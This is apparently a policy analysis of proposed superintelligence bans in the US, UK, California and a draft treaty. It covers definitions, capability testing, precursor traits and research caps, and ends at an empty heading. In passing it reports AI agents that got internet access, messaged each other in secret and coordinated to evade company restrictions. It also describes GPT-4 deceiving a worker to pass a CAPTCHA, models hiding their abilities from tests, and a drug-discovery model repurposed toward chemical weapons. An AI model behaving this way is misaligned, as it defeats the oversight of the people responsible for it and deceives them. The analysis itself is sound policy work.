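S. 2938 is harder to apply to an assistant. For example, Sanders's office describes an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents (models set up to carry out many steps without asking) at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The agents were autonomous and got around human oversight, but S. 2938 requires that the AI be able to "modify or enhance its own functions". A prosecutor might argue that internet access was an enhancement, and a defence lawyer would answer that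 the agents had changed their surroundings, not themselves.

The word "circumvent" is the part of the British definition that comes closest to covering an assistant that is good at breaking into computer networks. Whether the definition covers the assistant depends on how much damage it could do before the authorities stopped it. The kill-switch definition probably excludes it, because few people would accept that today's assistants can upend international stability.

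AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's narrow scientific model for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is far better at this task than any biologist. The words "broad range" and "most" in the American definitions exclude it because it does only one kind of task. A paraphrase can easily lose those words, as in Fortune's phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability", which on its own would cover a pocket calculator.

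Another Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI as systems that could equal or surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and explicitly distinguishes them from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains", according to the copy on congress.wiki. "Designed" refers to what the developer intended. A model built for chemistry that turned out to be good at everything might count as narrow by its design and general by its abilities, and the definition does not specify which takes priority.

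The British bill does not require a system to have broad abilities to count as a superintelligence. AlphaFold is outside the bill because it threatens no authority. But a model that could only break codes might count if it could read the army's and the intelligence services' messages, since that might render those services ineffective. ControlAI could reasonably reply that such a model is dangerous whatever it is called. A model that designs viruses is a less obvious case under section 3, because the damage would come from the disease and not from a capability to defeat the authorities. The bill addresses that case mainly through its list of warning signs.

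The search tool seems to fall outside every definition, except that the words "domains" and "modified" leave some doubt. If a domain means a subject, such as tax or medicine, a tool that answers questions in fifty subjects better than most people can covers a broad range of domains. An American court would probably not read a criminal law that way, since courts resolve serious ambiguity in favour of the accused.

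The phrase "can easily be modified" is the greater worry. The owner's instructions confine the model to the documents her software finds. If she deletes a few lines of them, she has a general assistant with whatever abilities her supplier's model has. So if that model is a superintelligence, her tool can easily be modified to exhibit the same abilities, and a court might count the tool as a superintelligence too. If the model isn't one, she could hardly make it one by rewriting her instructions. S. 2938 supports treating the tool as a system in its own right, because it defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool".

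Section 3 of the British bill does not mention modification. The bill defines an AI system very widely, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which would cover both a spam filter and the search tool. But a tool that can only return text about its owner's documents cannot neutralise the police.

| Definition | Current assistant | AlphaFold | Search tool |
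|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September | Probably covered ("match", "broad range") | Not covered ("broad range") | Possibly covered if its model is ("easily be modified") |
| S. 5493, as reported | Unclear (which "human"?) | Not covered ("most") | Depends on its model, if the bill keeps "easily be modified" |
| S. 2938 | Doubtful (needs all three traits) | Not covered ("most") | Possibly covered if its model is ("easily be modified") |
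| UK bill, section 3 | Doubtful, unless very good at hacking ("circumvent", "serious damage") | Not covered (defeats no authority) | Not covered (no "serious damage") |
| UK kill-switch amendment | Probably not covered ("upend international stability") | Not covered ("escape human oversight") | Not covered ("autonomously") |

### Proving what a system can do

Even when a definition is clear, someone still has to determine whether a system meets it, which usually requires a finished model. Developers therefore cannot know in advance whether they will violate a ban on developing superintelligence.

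The British bill makes recklessness a crime as well as intent. A developer is reckless if its work carried a substantial risk of producing, or helping to produce, a superintelligence, and the developer ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. The court must consider whether the developer failed to act on warnings or test results. This makes the rule workable before anyone has built the forbidden system, although a jury would have to judge a technical forecast on which experts disagree.

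Tests on a finished model can mislead too, because its performance depends on the prompt. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a large model called PaLM a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary example questions and answers in the prompt, it solved about 18 per cent. When they added worked reasoning to the examples, it solved about 57 per cent without any retraining. A regulator who tested it with the ordinary prompt would have underestimated its ability on these problems by a factor of about three.

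The software around a model matters just as much. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task on 5 per cent of attempts, and a customer writes a program that lets the model try 50 times and checks each result automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. One could fairly say that the customer's system succeeds at a task the model fails. Under the American definitions, much would depend on whether adding such a program counts as an easy modification.

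Developers would also have less reason to test what their models can do. At present a company gains customers by showing how capable its model is. If a high score could lead to prison, the company would do better to test lightly and publish little. Tests may also understate a model's abilities if it has learned to recognise them, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them.

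S. 2938 defines scheming to include an AI system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". It requires the testing programme to use attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, with testers as expert as sophisticated malicious actors, and to arrange independent and blind assessments where feasible. These precautions would raise the chance of finding a hidden ability, but no amount of testing can show that one is absent. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time, and a popular product might get 300 requests in a second.

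It therefore matters who bears the burden of proof. If prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could defeat the armed forces, they may never convict anyone in time, since nobody can safely test this. If developers must prove that their systems could not, they may never be able to release anything. For the warning-sign abilities, the British bill takes a middle course. Regulations may set test methods and thresholds, but a result is only evidence of a material improvement and is never conclusive. The judgement depends on what a person with relevant expertise would conclude from the evidence available at the time, so a company can dispute a misleading score but cannot rely on a good one.

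### Perplexity as a measure of ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a more numerical approach, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

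Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage one word or word fragment at a time and records the probability that it gave to whatever came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Since predicting text well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable.

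Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A legal limit based on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, faces two serious objections. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, such as fixing a program, and can make it much better at them without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the limit could use it to keep improving its model. Second, a company could game the score without much skill. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90 per cent, for a perplexity of about 1.1. If the company flattens the model's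 probabilities so that the same word gets 50 per cent, perplexity rises to 2 and the model looks much weaker. The word is still the model's first choice, so a user who always takes the first choice gets the same answers as before.

The scale also has no obvious point that marks human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word fragment than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure AI passed human ability years ago, so a limit on how far it may exceed people would have to be calibrated some other way.

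Still, perplexity would have some advantages for a drafter over "most domains or tasks". Two laboratories that used the same secret text and the same counting rules would get the same number for the same model. Companies can also forecast it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final score on a closely related measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A legislature could therefore apply the limit before a large training run, as it can with compute. Because perplexity measures the result of training, a more efficient method would not carry a model past the limit unnoticed, unless the gain came from reinforcement learning or better surrounding software.

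A court could not tell from a model's perplexity whether the model could defeat an army, or even whether it was dangerous. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity to decide when a company must show its safeguards, and an imperfect measure is easier to defend for that purpose than for defining a crime with a 20-year sentence. It would also classify the simpler cases quite well. AlphaFold does not predict text, so it has no meaningful score. The owner of the search tool could rewrite her software without changing the perplexity of her supplier's model, and only the supplier would have to measure it.

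## Do bans on warning signs reach AI products already in use?

A ban that covers only superintelligence may apply too late. Tests of ability usually need a finished model, and by then a prosecution would achieve little if the sponsors are right about the danger. A system able to disempower humanity could presumably also copy itself to other computers or persuade someone not to switch it off. Drafters therefore also restrict "precursors", the American and British bills' term for traits, inputs and research that might lead to superintelligence.

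Criminal law already punishes some steps towards a crime. Many American states forbid carrying a crowbar or lock picks with intent to burgle. Police can therefore act before a break-in, and the intent requirement protects locksmiths. As Reason describes it, the Sanders–Casar bill has no equivalent protection, so a developer could break the law by building a system with a prohibited trait even if she had no interest in superintelligence.

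### The traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason and Roll Call between them name five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping people design weapons they could not design alone
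- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment applies "internally or externally". Without the word "internally", a company could keep its best model off the market and use it to build the next one.

A system can have one of these traits much more easily than it can meet the definition of superintelligence, because it doesn't have to be good at most things. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professional players partly by bluffing, so on a literal reading it can deceive humans. No sensible prosecutor would bring that case, and a court could probably throw it out because bluffing at poker could not lead to superintelligence. But that defence works only if the phrase "could lead to" limits each item on the list. If Congress has already decided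 that all six traits count, the defence would fail.

The phrase could also make the list longer. American courts often treat a list that follows a general definition as a set of examples, especially if the word "including" introduces it. If the six traits are only examples, the ban might also cover long-term memory and the ability to plan, since both could lead to superintelligence. A developer then could not be sure that her system complies by checking it against the six traits alone.

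### Do current models have the traits?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill from Sanders and Casar would reach AI products already in use, and that its sponsors have admitted this. Their press release introducing the bill said today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of warning signs. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop today.

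A court would give a press release little weight next to the words of a statute, but for several of the traits the objection holds without the press release. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted are enough to show the hacking trait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The evidence of deception is older. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a freelance worker to solve an "are you human?" puzzle for it by pretending to have poor eyesight.

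Whether current models modify their own functions depends on what counts as a function. An AI coding agent can rewrite the software that runs it, and a spam filter that learns from each message its owner deletes changes how it behaves, but neither necessarily makes deep changes to its own weights. Roll Call's paraphrase of the trait does not require the change to be large or dangerous, whereas the similar test in S. 2938 concerns changes that could plausibly defeat human control.

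The research trait is harder to judge, but Schlangen cites a relevant estimate. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

Suppose the earlier pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without it would be below 1.5, so AI makes progress more than a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5). If AI accounts for the whole increase, it doubles the pace. A doubling would probably count as "greatly", but a one-third increase might not. The calculation may understate the effect, since researchers were already using AI during the earlier period.

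Schlangen accepts that people could argue over "greatly" but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. That is grammatically correct, but the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research. A company could argue that its model automates only some steps, such as writing code and running experiments, while people still choose what to investigate. If automating any step is enough, the wording would also cover software that has existed for years, such as programs that try hundreds of training settings and keep the best. These programs are standard in university laboratories and are not regarded as a takeover risk.

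So the objection is strong for the leading general-purpose models but weaker for AI products in general, many of which do nothing on the list. For example, a model that reads X-rays is unlikely to hack or deceive anyone.

### Is covering current models a mistake?

Supporters could reply that the bill should cover some current models, since those models are the reason for it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who backs the bill in a personal capacity. Scholz thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that would consider losing today's best assistants a minor harm by comparison, and would think it a mistake for the law to exempt them.

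That reply is coherent, but it is hard to combine with reassurance about existing products. If the press release describes current models accurately, the bill would ban at least some of them. If the description is exaggerated, current models may be legal, but the sponsors have less evidence that the danger is close.

Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI systems is true of the pause, which has its own definition, but it doesn't settle what the separate ban on precursor traits covers. Casar also spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call, and the ban could reach some medical AI. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a small drug-discovery model and changed its scoring so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours the model had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A model like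 this is the kind of AI that Casar hopes for, but it also plainly has some capacity to help design chemical weapons.

The Alliance for Secure AI called for a more measured approach, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, did not name the precursor traits, so the call is not directly relevant to this dispute. He seems to prefer an agreement with China, since earlier in September he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

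The early summary by Sanders and Casar suggests a possible middle way, in which the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. A supplier could then perhaps keep a model on the market by training the forbidden ability out of it. Engineers are not yet good at this. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several methods for making a model forget facts. When they retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts. An agency might accept such incomplete removal for a model on a company's own servers, where customers cannot retrain it freely, but it would be much less useful for a model that anyone can download.

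Companies more often add filters that refuse dangerous requests. If the test applies to the whole system that customers use, an assistant that reliably refuses to hack might not display the trait. If it applies to what the underlying model can do, the filter makes no difference. The definition of the research trait uses the word "capacity", which favours the second, stricter reading. Under that reading, a model that can do AI research has the trait even if a customer only asks it about tax.

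### Reckless violations

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The maximum prison term of 20 years would apply "in some cases", according to Cappelletti. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. A developer who trains a model for office work, sees in testing that it can break into computers and still releases it could be guilty even though she never wanted a hacking tool.

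Supporters have a good reason to include recklessness. Dangerous traits can emerge from general training without the developer intending them, so almost no company would be liable under a law limited to intentional violations. But recklessness is a problem when combined with a list of traits that current models may already have. It works well in driving law because drivers know roughly what dangerous driving looks like, whereas an AI developer has to judge the risk that her system has a trait whose boundaries are unclear.

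The rule could also affect customers, since suppliers publish reports on what their models can do. Suppose a supplier reports that its new model found and exploited flaws in several test networks. A firm that keeps a copy of the model after reading the report knows of the risk. It would have a better defence if it never read such reports, so the safety law would give firms a reason not to read them.

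### What "possess" and "deploy" mean for a customer

Most firms that use AI do not develop it, so whether the bill covers them depends on the meaning of "possess" and "deploy". Neither Reason nor Roll Call reports a definition of either word. If the bill does not define them, courts would start from their ordinary legal meanings.

Under American law, a person has actual possession of something in her physical custody. She has constructive possession of something held elsewhere if she has the power and intent to control it, as the Supreme Court said in *Henderson v. United States* in 2015. A firm that calls a model over the internet has neither kind of possession, because it cannot copy, change or delete the weights, and the supplier can cut off its access at any time. So the owner of the search tool probably does not possess the model behind it.

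A firm that downloads open weights, which some developers publish for anyone to use, is in a very different position because it has the model on its own disk, much as it might have any other illegal file. Renting a server to store the weights would not change that, because the firm would still control them. Deleting the copy that staff use would not be enough either if a backup contains another.

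A ban on possession could therefore affect far more people than a ban on development. Meta reported in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded more than a billion times. Many of those were repeat downloads, and plenty of the models are too weak to have most of the listed traits. Still, if a court found that one popular open model could deceive people or speed up AI research, everyone who knew this and kept a copy would be at legal risk. The drafters had a clear reason to include possession, since no one can control a dangerous model that is on thousands of hard drives. A grace period for deleting copies would make the ban less unfair while still limiting the spread of such models.

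"Deploy" is less settled, because legislatures have defined it differently. Colorado's AI law of 2024 defined it as "to use" an AI system of the kind it regulated. California's frontier AI law of 2025 defines it as making a frontier model available to a third party. An accountancy firm that gives its staff an assistant built on a covered model deploys the model under Colorado's definition but not under California's, because the supplier made the model available.

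The words "internally or externally" favour the broader meaning of "deploy", because a company that gives a model to its own staff is not making it available to a third party. The sponsors presumably had in mind an AI company running its own unreleased model, but if "deploy" includes putting a model into use inside an organisation, an accountancy firm could deploy one too. A court might still confine the word to developers, because otherwise the employers of millions of office workers would be breaking a criminal law. A drafter could avoid the question by defining "deploy" as something only a model's developer does.

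The word "fund" matters less to customers, because someone who pays for answers is buying a service, which people don't normally call funding. The word fits an investor who pays for a training run much better.

None of this protects a product whose supplier has to shut down. If the model behind an application has a listed trait, the supplier is deploying that model under any definition of "deploy" and would have to withdraw or change it. The meaning of the ban's verbs determines whether the customer also risks prosecution.

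### The pause on "advanced" AI has its own definition

The bill's temporary pause depends on training computation, not on an AI's traits. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines "advanced" AI by a threshold of 10^25 training operations.

A model can fall outside the pause and still be illegal, because only the pause depends on training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the compute that would trigger the pause, so the pause would not apply to a similar model. But the permanent ban would apply if the finished model displayed a single precursor trait. The same is true of the drug-discovery model that proposed VX, which is smaller by many orders of magnitude.

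The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, and the government would have much of the control over how long it lasts. A president who liked the law could deliberately extend the pause by leaving posts empty. A president who disliked the law could also leave posts empty, but this would extend the pause, presumably against that president's wishes.

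After the pause, Stan writes, the department would have to charter every company that "builds or sells" such systems. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call. Press accounts describe a halt to development, so an assistant already on sale could stay on sale during the pause if it had none of the listed traits.

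The word "sells" leaves some doubt about who would later need a charter. A cloud company that resells access to another company's model would seem to need one. It is less clear whether a small firm sells advanced AI when it charges for a product that sends questions to such a model. If it does, thousands of firms would need federal charters, and a newly staffed department would have to process them all.

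### How the British bill treats precursors

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and sets different rules for each. An accelerant is a research objective, and the only one the bill requires ministers to name is automated AI research.

| Precursor | What it is | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input, such as computing capacity | Suppliers record and report who gets it | Civil penalty |
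| Skill | An ability such as hacking without meaningful human direction | Developers take set precautions against improving it | A fine, or life in prison for work designed to improve it |
| Accelerant | A research objective, such as automated AI research | Nobody may pursue it intentionally | Life in prison |

Section 4 of ControlAI's bill defines a precursor resource as something "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput". It must also be an essential input to a process that materially contributes to developing a superintelligence, and a minister must have named it in regulations. The bill requires the minister to name compute and allows the minister to add other resources later. These regulations take effect unless Parliament votes them down.

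The minister then decides which suppliers to regulate, giving priority to those that provide a significant share of the national total. Each designated supplier gets a notice with reasons, and its name goes on a public register. It has to record who its customers are, how much compute each gets and, as far as it knows, what they will use it for. It must also report, at set intervals, its total capacity and the share that goes to each large customer.

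A supplier can meet most of these duties by counting. If a data-centre company rents out 10,000 H100 chips and the regulations require it to report every customer with more than 10 per cent of its capacity, it has to report anyone who rents more than 1,000 chips. It does not have to test a model, interpret "deceive" or guess what might lead to superintelligence. It also knows that the duties apply to it, because it has received a notice.

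American law regulates cold medicine in a similar way. Pseudoephedrine unblocks noses but is also an ingredient of methamphetamine, so since 2006 federal law has limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and required shops to keep a logbook. A pharmacist can follow the rule without working out which customers make methamphetamine, and people with colds can still buy the medicine. The British bill is less strict because it doesn't limit how much compute anyone may have.

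This is partly why the resource rule can be so clear. A mistake about who belongs on the register means some paperwork for a supplier, whereas a mistake about a precursor trait in the American bill could put a developer out of business. The rule also gives regulators less information than they might like. A customer can rent 900 chips from each of ten suppliers of that size and stay below every reporting threshold, although each supplier would still have the customer in its own records. A customer that gives a false purpose may also go unnoticed, since the supplier records only what it knows.

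There is still some uncertainty about who counts as a supplier of compute. The bill defines compute as capacity from chips "designed or configured primarily" to accelerate AI work. Recent smartphones contain a small processor designed for that, so a phone shop arguably supplies compute. The minister is very unlikely to designate a phone shop, but the bill requires every supplier, designated or not, to report a customer it suspects of using compute to commit an offence under the bill. The government would have to publish guidance on what should make a supplier suspicious.

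The British bill is closer to the American one on skills, since the four that ministers must name include hacking and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. But the British offence concerns improving a model's skills. A company that works to make its model materially better at hacking may commit a crime, and even without that aim, the bill presumes that its work carried a substantial risk if such an improvement results. The bill contains no offence of possession, and its ban on deployment and operation covers only superintelligence, so a British firm could go on using an assistant that was already good at hacking.

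A product already in use in the UK might even get a better model, because the bill's offences apply only to activities carried out in the UK. The bill defines these as activities with a substantial part of their steps there. An American supplier that trained its next model entirely in Texas would not break British law, and its British customers could use the model unless it was a superintelligence.

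Ministers could still stop an existing product. If they reasonably believe that a precursor skill in an AI system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, they can order whoever developed or operates the system to restrict its use. Before issuing the order, they must consider its effect on lawful activities and whether something less restrictive would work. The order can last up to six months, and ministers can renew it. The recipient need not have broken any rule, so a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could receive an order because of a skill it never uses.

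## Can a ban target AI research instead of AI models?

The British rule on automated AI research forbids people to pursue a certain goal, whichever model they use. A legislature could design an entire ban this way. Companies could keep selling their current models and customers could keep using them, but nobody could do the work that makes the next model stronger. The law would have to define which work counts as AI research, and much of that work looks like ordinary programming. Otherwise, this seems the mildest kind of ban for people who run applications, since they do no AI research.

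MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by their estimate threefold a year. The treaty's inspectors would monitor every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips. After three years at that rate, a developer could get the results of a 16-chip cluster from less than one chip (16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6), and inspectors could not monitor every computer that has one.

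Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. Researchers might also find a wholly different way to build AI that needs far less compute, and a limit on training compute would then restrict very little.

### The research that MIRI's draft restricts

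The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine inspections. This includes better ways of training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required. It also covers methods for spreading a training run across sites that inspectors don't watch, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The restrictions would therefore apply to chip designers who have never trained a model.

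Research on specific applications remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

A Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor and open to review, and "banned" work, which they must prevent. Researchers can ask the division which category their project belongs to. The division can change the categories, but either the United States or China can veto a change.

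Under the draft, countries may not assist banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing. In the United States, that would raise a First Amendment question. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. Secrecy is also harder to justify in AI, because researchers have already published many of the basic methods.

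To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and, according to the draft's own commentary, a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

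### Efficiency, interpretability and ordinary machine learning

Work on efficiency is the clearest target, but the draft is inconsistent about how much of it to stop. The article restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute required, while Scher and colleagues' notes on the article extend the ban to any work that could make training more efficient. The difference is large because small gains compound. A method that saves 9 per cent of the compute isn't dramatic, but twelve such methods in a year would cut the compute to about a third (0.91¹² ≈ 0.32), which is the rate of progress that worries Scher and colleagues.

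The draft's list of approved training techniques provides a second safeguard, since a researcher could lawfully discover a small improvement and still be unable to use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model, is on neither the restricted list nor the encouraged one. It is probably legal, since understanding a model does not usually make it more capable. Scher and colleagues also have good reason to want this research, because one of their suggested conditions for lifting the ban is that safety researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years.

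But safety research can improve models a great deal. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train language models to follow instructions better. People preferred the answers of their model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The work was meant to make models do what people want, but it also gave OpenAI a far cheaper way to make a useful model. The Research Controls division would have had to decide whether the aim or the result counted. An explicit exemption for safety research would not settle this, since a company could describe almost any improvement in a model's behaviour as safety work.

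Ordinary machine learning has the same problem. The draft allows a hospital team to train a model on X-rays using standard methods. If the team invents a better method, the legality of its work depends on whether the method also works for general-purpose models, which the team may not know. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. Translation is a specific application, so the work might well have counted as research the draft encourages when it was published.

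### California would limit the share of compute that goes to research

Senator Becker's bill, SB 27, limits how much frontier research the largest developers may do and which models they may use for it, mostly without classifying research by topic. The bill covers a company only if it spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, including compute and staff pay, and has a model above 10^25 FLOP. A drug company with a research budget of $10 billion is therefore outside the bill unless it also builds frontier models. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the targets as the five fastest-moving labs.

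From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its compute that a covered company could use for frontier research and development. Lifland and colleagues explain that such work includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.

Suppose the legislature caps research at 30 per cent of a company's compute, and a company uses 60 units for research and 40 for everything else, mostly serving customers. If its other uses stay at 40 units, it would have to cut research to about 17 units, or 30 per cent of the new total of 57. But the cap would allow more research as a company's business grew, so a rival with ten times as many customers could do ten times as much. Companies would therefore have a reason to cut prices and attract more customers, which would be good for people who run applications. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee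 who writes as Roon supports other parts of the bill but has mixed feelings about it because of the fractional cap.

The state's Office of Emergency Services would gain its own powers in July 2027. It could slow progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. Focal News says it would also adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on capabilities. If so, the office could go from rationing research to banning stronger models without a new vote.

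The state would rely on monthly reports to check compliance. These would show how each company divides its compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland and colleagues say that independent verification would not be required until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap starts, and that the regulator could not audit companies itself before then.

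They also object that each company may choose how to count its operations. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If a company uses half its chips for research in 16 bits and half to serve customers in 8 bits, it could report that research takes up only a third of its raw operations, even though it takes up half its chips.

### Customers get the new model before the researchers do

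SB 27 would also make companies wait before using a new model for their own research. For a set period after a company last changes the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier designs or training processes. The company could still train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security.

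The length of the wait is also left blank. If it were 90 days and a company finished a model on 1 June, customers could use it that day, but the company's own researchers would have to work with an older model until 30 August. If the company changed the weights on 1 July, its researchers would have to wait until 29 September to use the changed version.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun something similar. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He called this an experiment. No regulator enforces it, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

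How much a wait slows a company down depends on how much better the new model is at research:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. During a 14-day wait, the company does 14 days of work at the old pace. If the new model would have made research 1.2 times as fast, that work would have taken 11.7 days, so the company loses 2.3 days. With a tenfold speed-up, it loses 12.6 days. If the wait were 90 days, the company would lose 15 days with the 1.2-fold speed-up and 81 days with the tenfold one.

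A wait has little effect while people still do most of the research, and a much larger effect once AI does nearly all of it. Lifland and colleagues therefore favour combining the wait with a cap on compute, which they expect to slow companies down at once.

### Ways around the California limits

Lifland and colleagues worry most that SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could reserve its newest large model for customers and use a smaller, exempt model for research. They think training methods are probably improving fast enough that a new model below the threshold can beat the older, larger models that researchers could use after a wait of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

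General progress may not be enough to close the gap between small models and the largest ones. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old one that took about 3 × 10^25, but Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. Distillation could close much of the gap. During the wait, a company might train a small model on the large one's answers and give it to its researchers immediately. The company could argue that this doesn't improve a frontier model, because the small one is below the threshold. Even if the small model remained somewhat weaker, it might be good enough for most research tasks.

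Companies could use the same exemption to avoid the bill altogether. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company that moved enough of its work to smaller models might no longer qualify as a very large developer.

A startup that isn't covered can also buy access to a new model on its first day and use it for AI research, without waiting or affecting the supplier's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results will get back to the large companies. The supplier might buy the startup, license its method or read its paper.

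To close this route, the supplier would have to find out which customers were doing frontier research, perhaps by asking for a declaration or reading what they send to the model. Thousands of firms with no interest in AI research would face the same checks. A drafter who wants to leave applications alone may have to accept that some banned research will continue through startups, or limit the checks to customers who use very large amounts of compute.

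The penalties are civil, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is greater, but the percentage is also left blank. A company that expected an enormous advantage from faster research might pay $1 million a day and continue, so the percentage could determine whether the fine deters it.

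Even without these gaps, the bill's limits may start too late for its supporters. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gives May 2027 as his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, only weeks after the limits would begin. He and his colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill could provide about a year of extra time. Someone who expects such a system in the 2040s could argue that California has time to write a better bill. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

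Congress could also block SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan federal discussion draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but SB 27 would be an obvious target.

### One coding assistant, in an AI lab and in a bakery

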